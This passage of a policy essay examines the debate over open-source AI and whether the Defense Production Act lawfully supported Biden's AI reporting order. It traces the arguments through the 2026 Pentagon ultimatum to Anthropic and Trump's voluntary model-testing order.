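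After Trump revoked the order, a16z increasingly cited competition with China in its arguments. Casado had already told the Senate forum in 2023 that overbearing rules would hand the lead to Beijing. By August 2025, he and colleagues were complaining that people had wrongly equated open source with nuclear risk, and they credited China's rapid progress with helping to change the debate. The firm's policy staff repeated in *The Little Tech Agenda for AI* that lawmakers should regulate harmful uses and "keep open source open".

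Andreessen Horowitz says that 80% of developers building with open-source tools use Chinese ones. It argues that whoever supplies the models underlying other people's products can influence the technology's direction and the norms built into it. The 80% figure covers only developers who had already chosen open tools. It is also weak evidence against Biden's order, because the order lasted less than fifteen months and never required an American company to keep its weights private.

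In July 2026 the threat of restrictions came from the Trump administration, which was debating how to respond to advanced Chinese models. Semafor's *Tech leaders back open-source AI* (2026) describes the industry letter of 24 July as an attempt to prevent possible limits. TechRadar reports that Moonshot, a Chinese company, denied accusations that it had distilled Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to build its open model Kimi K3.

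The 25 original signatories included a16z, Mistral and Replit, whose leaders had backed the 2023 letter, as well as Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and IBM. OpenAI signed later, but Google and Anthropic did not sign. In 2023, a16z had presented open source as the startups' defense against Big Tech, while Microsoft's president supported licensing. Three years later, a16z and Microsoft were asking Washington for the same thing, so the dispute no longer divides small companies from large ones, and may never have done so.

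The signatories argued that outside researchers can examine open models and find weaknesses, that defenders against cyberattacks need models as capable as the attackers', and that relying on a few closed systems creates single points of failure. Their case was more careful than the 2023 letter's and did not claim that anyone had solved the black box problem. They asked policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" and to treat unlawful copying of closed models separately from ordinary distillation.

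Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, replied that he too opposed banning open models and called such a ban protectionist and ineffective. But he rejected the claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. "It seems at least as likely to me that the opposite will be true", he told Fortune (2026). He wanted stronger safety testing for all models, open or closed.

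## Was the Defense Production Act the right legal basis?

Even a cheap and sensible reporting requirement is unlawful if neither Congress nor the Constitution gives the president authority to impose it. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, which dates from the Korean War. His critics said he had turned a law for supplying the military into a way of regulating software. This objection is more serious than the claim that the threshold would wipe out startups, though a16z did little to advance it.

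### What the Act lets a president do

The DPA contains many separate powers, some narrow and some broad, though politicians often talk about it as one sweeping power to take over industry. The COVID-19 pandemic reinforced that impression, according to *A DPA for the 21st Century*, a report from CSET, a Georgetown University research center. The Act once had more powers, including powers to requisition property and to cap prices and wages, but Congress let those expire in 1953, according to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense.

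*The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) describes the three remaining titles of the Defense Production Act, which include three powers relevant here.

| Part of the Act | What the president can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Title I | Make companies accept government contracts and put them ahead of other orders | Trump directed General Motors to make ventilators during the pandemic |
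| Title III | Fund production through loans, purchases and subsidies | Trump invoked it in April 2026 to expand natural gas supply |
| Title VII, section 705 | Demand information from companies | Commerce surveys industries that supply the military |

Section 4.2 of the order cited the DPA as a whole. Its stated aim was "the continuous availability of safe, reliable, and effective AI", including for national defense and the protection of critical infrastructure. The section did not require any company to sell AI to the government, and it provided no money to build AI.

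Section 705 is the power that fits. As quoted in *Executive Orders on AI* (Mehra, 2025), it lets the president "require such reports" from any person as are "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion, to the enforcement or administration" of the Act. He may also collect information for "industry studies assessing the capabilities of the United States industrial base" to support national defense. The words "in his discretion" are very broad, but the reports must still serve one of those two purposes.

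### Who made the legal objection

a16z's published case against the order contains no developed argument about the DPA. Casado's Senate statement and *The Little Tech Agenda* leave it out, and the founders' podcast complaints were about other things. Ramaswamy and colleagues object that reporting requirements burden startups, which would be just as true if Congress had passed the requirements itself.

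Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist at the Federal Trade Commission who ran AI policy at the Abundance Institute, a pro-technology nonprofit, made the fullest early version of the argument against using the DPA. In *Government Overreach in the Presidential Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence*, Chilson (2024) argued that the DPA could not support section 4.2 because the Act exists to spur production, only Congress can make laws, and there was no emergency. He cited Sinofsky of a16z only on how much software the order's definition of AI covered.

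Chilson testified on 21 March 2024 at a House Oversight subcommittee hearing titled *White House Overreach on AI*. Nancy Mace, the Republican who chaired the subcommittee, called this use of the DPA "quite frankly, illegal". She cited a letter in which 20 state attorneys general made much the same argument to the Commerce Secretary. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, said the order "flips the Defense Production Act on its head".

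Some of the criticism at the hearing was inaccurate. Mace said companies had to share their secrets "on a daily basis", but the order said "ongoing". Jennifer Huddleston of the libertarian Cato Institute said developers had to submit to "government-run red teaming", although the interim rules required no tests.

Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, considered the reporting rules mild and worth having, but he also thought it was bad that presidents kept invoking the DPA. Mehra, then a Yale law student writing for the free-market Mercatus Center, published the most detailed legal critique of the order's use of the Act in January 2025, the month Trump revoked the order.

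### Is reporting on AI a matter of defense production?

The critics begin with the purpose of the law, which Congress meant to ensure that American industry could supply what the country's defense required. At the hearing, Representative Tim Burchett asked what goods the order directed companies to produce, and Chilson answered that it directed them to produce documents.

That objection is stronger against the use of Title I or Title III than against Section 705, which exists to obtain documents. A government that may have to fund an industry, or have its own orders filled first, has reason to find out beforehand what the industry can make.

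Chilson's point about emergencies is weaker. Mehra, who agrees with his conclusion, quotes the Act as covering defense requirements "during peacetime, graduated mobilization, and national emergency". A House bill to renew the Act would let presidents use Title I only in a declared emergency or disaster, which suggests that current law has no such condition.

The critics also argue that AI models built for ordinary customers are not defense goods. Chilson said the United States already led the world in AI, so there was no shortage for the government to fix. Mehra adds that presidents have mostly used the Act for physical goods such as minerals, vaccines and masks.

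Congress has, however, widened the meaning of "national defense" several times. It added energy production in 1980, emergency preparedness in 1994 and, after the 11 September 2001 attacks, the protection of critical infrastructure, which can be "physical or cyber-based". Mehra concedes that advanced AI might count as critical infrastructure based on the Act's wording alone, but thinks the Act's history suggests otherwise.

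She also argues that the order rested on vague worries about ethics, bias and jobs. Those worries appear mainly in the order's general statements of purpose. Section 4.2 itself cites national defense, and its interim list of dangers on which companies had to report any test results included biological weapons and cyberattacks. Commerce made the connection to defense more directly in its 2024 proposal, arguing that manufacturers of military equipment were coming to rely on AI models.

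### Surveys and standing reports

Burchett asked whether any government had used the DPA to extract information from companies. Thierer said he knew of no case, and Chilson knew only of the new requests to AI companies. Yet Chilson wrote in his testimony for the same hearing that section 705 is most commonly used for "industrial base assessments", surveys in which Commerce asks companies what they can produce and what obstacles they face.

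Such surveys continue under Trump. In November 2026 the Pentagon and Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security announced a survey of about 500 manufacturers to find out what is holding back additive manufacturing, or industrial 3D printing, in the industries that supply the military. Newsroom America categorizes the survey under the Defense Production Act.

This precedent supports Biden's position that the government may question private companies. But the 3D printing survey is about obstacles to production, while section 4.2 required reports with no end date, including on how models performed in safety tests. Section 705 does not limit the president to one survey, but it does require a connection to the Act's purposes. The location and power of large computing clusters clearly bear on what American industry can supply. Whether a chatbot helps an amateur make a pathogen is important to know,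 but it is harder to describe as a fact about industrial capacity.

The order's defenders at the hearing did not take up this question. Gerald Connolly, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, said that Congress was "not doing our jobs" and had left a vacuum for the president to fill. Nicol Turner Lee of the Brookings Institution said Biden had invoked the DPA in the absence of congressional action. Congress's inaction explains why Biden wanted to act, but it does not give him the authority. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court refused to let President Truman seize steel mills during the Korean War.

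Chilson's constitutional argument is weak because it still depends on how broadly one reads section 705. If section 705 covers the reports, Congress has already authorized them, and the dozens of AI bills then pending could not cancel that authority unless they became law. If it doesn't, the order fails regardless of any pending bills.

### How a court might have ruled

No court ruled on section 4.2 before Trump revoked the order. Mehra thought judges might apply the major questions doctrine, under which the Supreme Court expects clear permission from Congress before the executive branch claims a power of great economic or political significance. She suggested the costs could be significant but said dollar figures weren't readily available. Commerce's estimate, published four months earlier, works out at about $2.5 million a year for all the companies together, even at a lawyer's rates. That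 is very small for a major questions case, although the political importance of AI might have mattered more.

Mehra objects largely to Biden's reasons for wanting the information, and her own proposals make the order look less extreme. She thinks courts would probably let Trump require AI companies to disclose security vulnerabilities if the purpose was to guard against foreign adversaries. She also suggests that he could use the DPA to make developers train their models to counter cyberattacks, which would interfere with a company's product far more than requiring a report does.

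The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* ranks the DPA among the most promising laws for overseeing advanced AI without new legislation, but says a full system for tracking and licensing models would almost certainly need a new statute. So a lawyer could defend the reports Biden's order required under section 705 without believing that the section allows the government to require licences.

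The order had a reasonable legal basis for requiring disclosure of who was building large models and where the computers were. Requiring companies with no government contract to keep submitting safety test results indefinitely was more open to legal challenge.

Representative William Timmons asked the witnesses whether executives could go to jail for failing to report, and none of them could say. Under Section 705, anyone who willfully refuses can be fined up to $10,000, imprisoned for up to a year, or both.

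### Did reporting lead to control?

Andreessen Horowitz and its allies worried that once officials had a list of developers and a legal definition of a large model, they could start requiring developers to get approval. This concerned them more than the reports themselves. Chilson told the subcommittee that the order offered "no limiting principle" on the use of the DPA, and he warned in his written testimony of a precedent for presidents to regulate the economy on their own.

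Biden's reporting system did not last long enough to show whether he was right. It ended about a year after the first reports, which Boak (2024) covered that January in *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*. Commerce's proposed rule included no power to approve or block a model.

The next attempt to use the Act on an AI company came from the Trump administration and was far more coercive. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until the end of the week to allow unrestricted military use of its technology. According to Associated Press' *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon's Anthropic ultimatum* (2026), officials warned that they might otherwise invoke the DPA or declare the company a supply chain risk.

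In *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, the law professor Rozenshtein (2026) writes that Hegseth was probably threatening to use Title I, which Rozenshtein calls an "enormous escalation" from Biden's use of Title VII. Rozenshtein thinks the government would have had the stronger side of a close argument if it only wanted Claude without the contractual restrictions, because it could say it was buying the same product on different terms. Forcing Anthropic to retrain the model would have been harder to justify, since the Act does not clearly let a president demand a product that a company does not make.

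The reports under Biden's order had stopped 13 months before the threat and did not lead to it, and Title I has been part of the Act from the start. But Rozenshtein thinks the order made it harder for Anthropic to argue that the DPA does not cover AI at all. This is the best evidence for Chilson's warning about precedent. The Pentagon's eagerness for a commercial model, however, counts against his claim that commercial AI has little to do with defense production.

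Some critics objected both times. Huddleston, who had opposed Biden's order at the 2024 hearing, also called the Pentagon's threat an overstep, the Cato Institute reported. Democrats objected this time, including Senator Elizabeth Warren, who said Congress had not passed the Act to give Trump and Hegseth "tools to extort American companies", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026). On 27 February Hegseth chose the other penalty and designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. In *Pentagon's Anthropic Designation Won't Survive First Contact with Legal System*, Endrias and Rozenshtein (2026) predicted that the designation would fail in court.

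### Voluntary testing and a suspended model

Unlike Biden's order, Trump's Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), does not mention the DPA. It told agencies to set up a voluntary system in which developers can give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to "other trusted partners". The government would also help choose which partners get this early access.

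The order has no compute threshold. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models it covers, using classified tests of how well they can carry out cyberattacks. This deals with the complaint that compute is a poor measure of danger, but a developer can no longer tell from its own figures whether a model is covered.

Under Trump's voluntary order, nothing in the section on model releases authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Biden's order had no such clause, and including one might have calmed some of its critics. *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing* reports that Brad Smith of Microsoft, who had supported licensing in 2023, called Trump's order "an important step".

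But the clause governs only how people read that section and does not stop officials from restricting a model by other means. By 9 July the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The model was reportedly Claude Fable 5, and the government reportedly also limited OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser in Trump's White House, argued that restrictions like these amounted to licensing.

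Ball's description is fair in practice, though not formally accurate. A licence requires a company to get permission before it releases a model, while an order to suspend a model comes after release. But a company that expects such an order will want the government's agreement before its next release. If officials can withhold that agreement without a published standard or a deadline, the company may be worse off than under a formal licence.

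a16z was therefore right that Washington might move to control which models people could use. It was wrong about the route and about which president to fear. The restrictions came from the administration its founders had endorsed, at a time when there was no federal reporting requirement. Mandatory reports might still have made such control easier, but the government evidently did not need them.

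Andreessen's reaction is unclear. Metaverse Post's *A16z's Marc Andreessen Defends Targeted AI Regulation* (2026) presents him in June as a defender of targeted rules. Coinlive describes a long post of his on X as satire, with exaggerated arguments for and against regulating AI. If both outlets were describing the same post, Metaverse Post mistook satire for his actual policy position.

### An Act close to expiring

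Trump has kept the DPA as an option. In September 2026 he said that it and other existing laws already let the government rein in dangerous AI (Phillips, 2026, *Powerful Cold War-era tool Trump could use in an AI emergency*). Experts warned that nobody had tested such powers on the most advanced models.

Most of the Act is temporary. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) explains that it lapsed in October and November 2025, and that Congress then extended it to 30 January 2026 and again to 30 September. Phillips reported that by mid-September the expiry date had moved to December. Section 705 is not among the few permanent provisions, so a lapse would end both the power Biden used and the one Hegseth threatened to use.

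The House renewal bill, which a committee approved 41 to 0 in April 2026, would extend the Act until September 2031. Its new emergency condition would restrict Title I, but the main changes that the Congressional Research Service lists include no similar limit on demanding information from companies. The National Taxpayers Union, which favors lower taxes and smaller government, wants to go further and make presidents seek approval from Congress for new interpretations of the Act. Under that rule, Biden would have had to ask Congress before requiring the reports.
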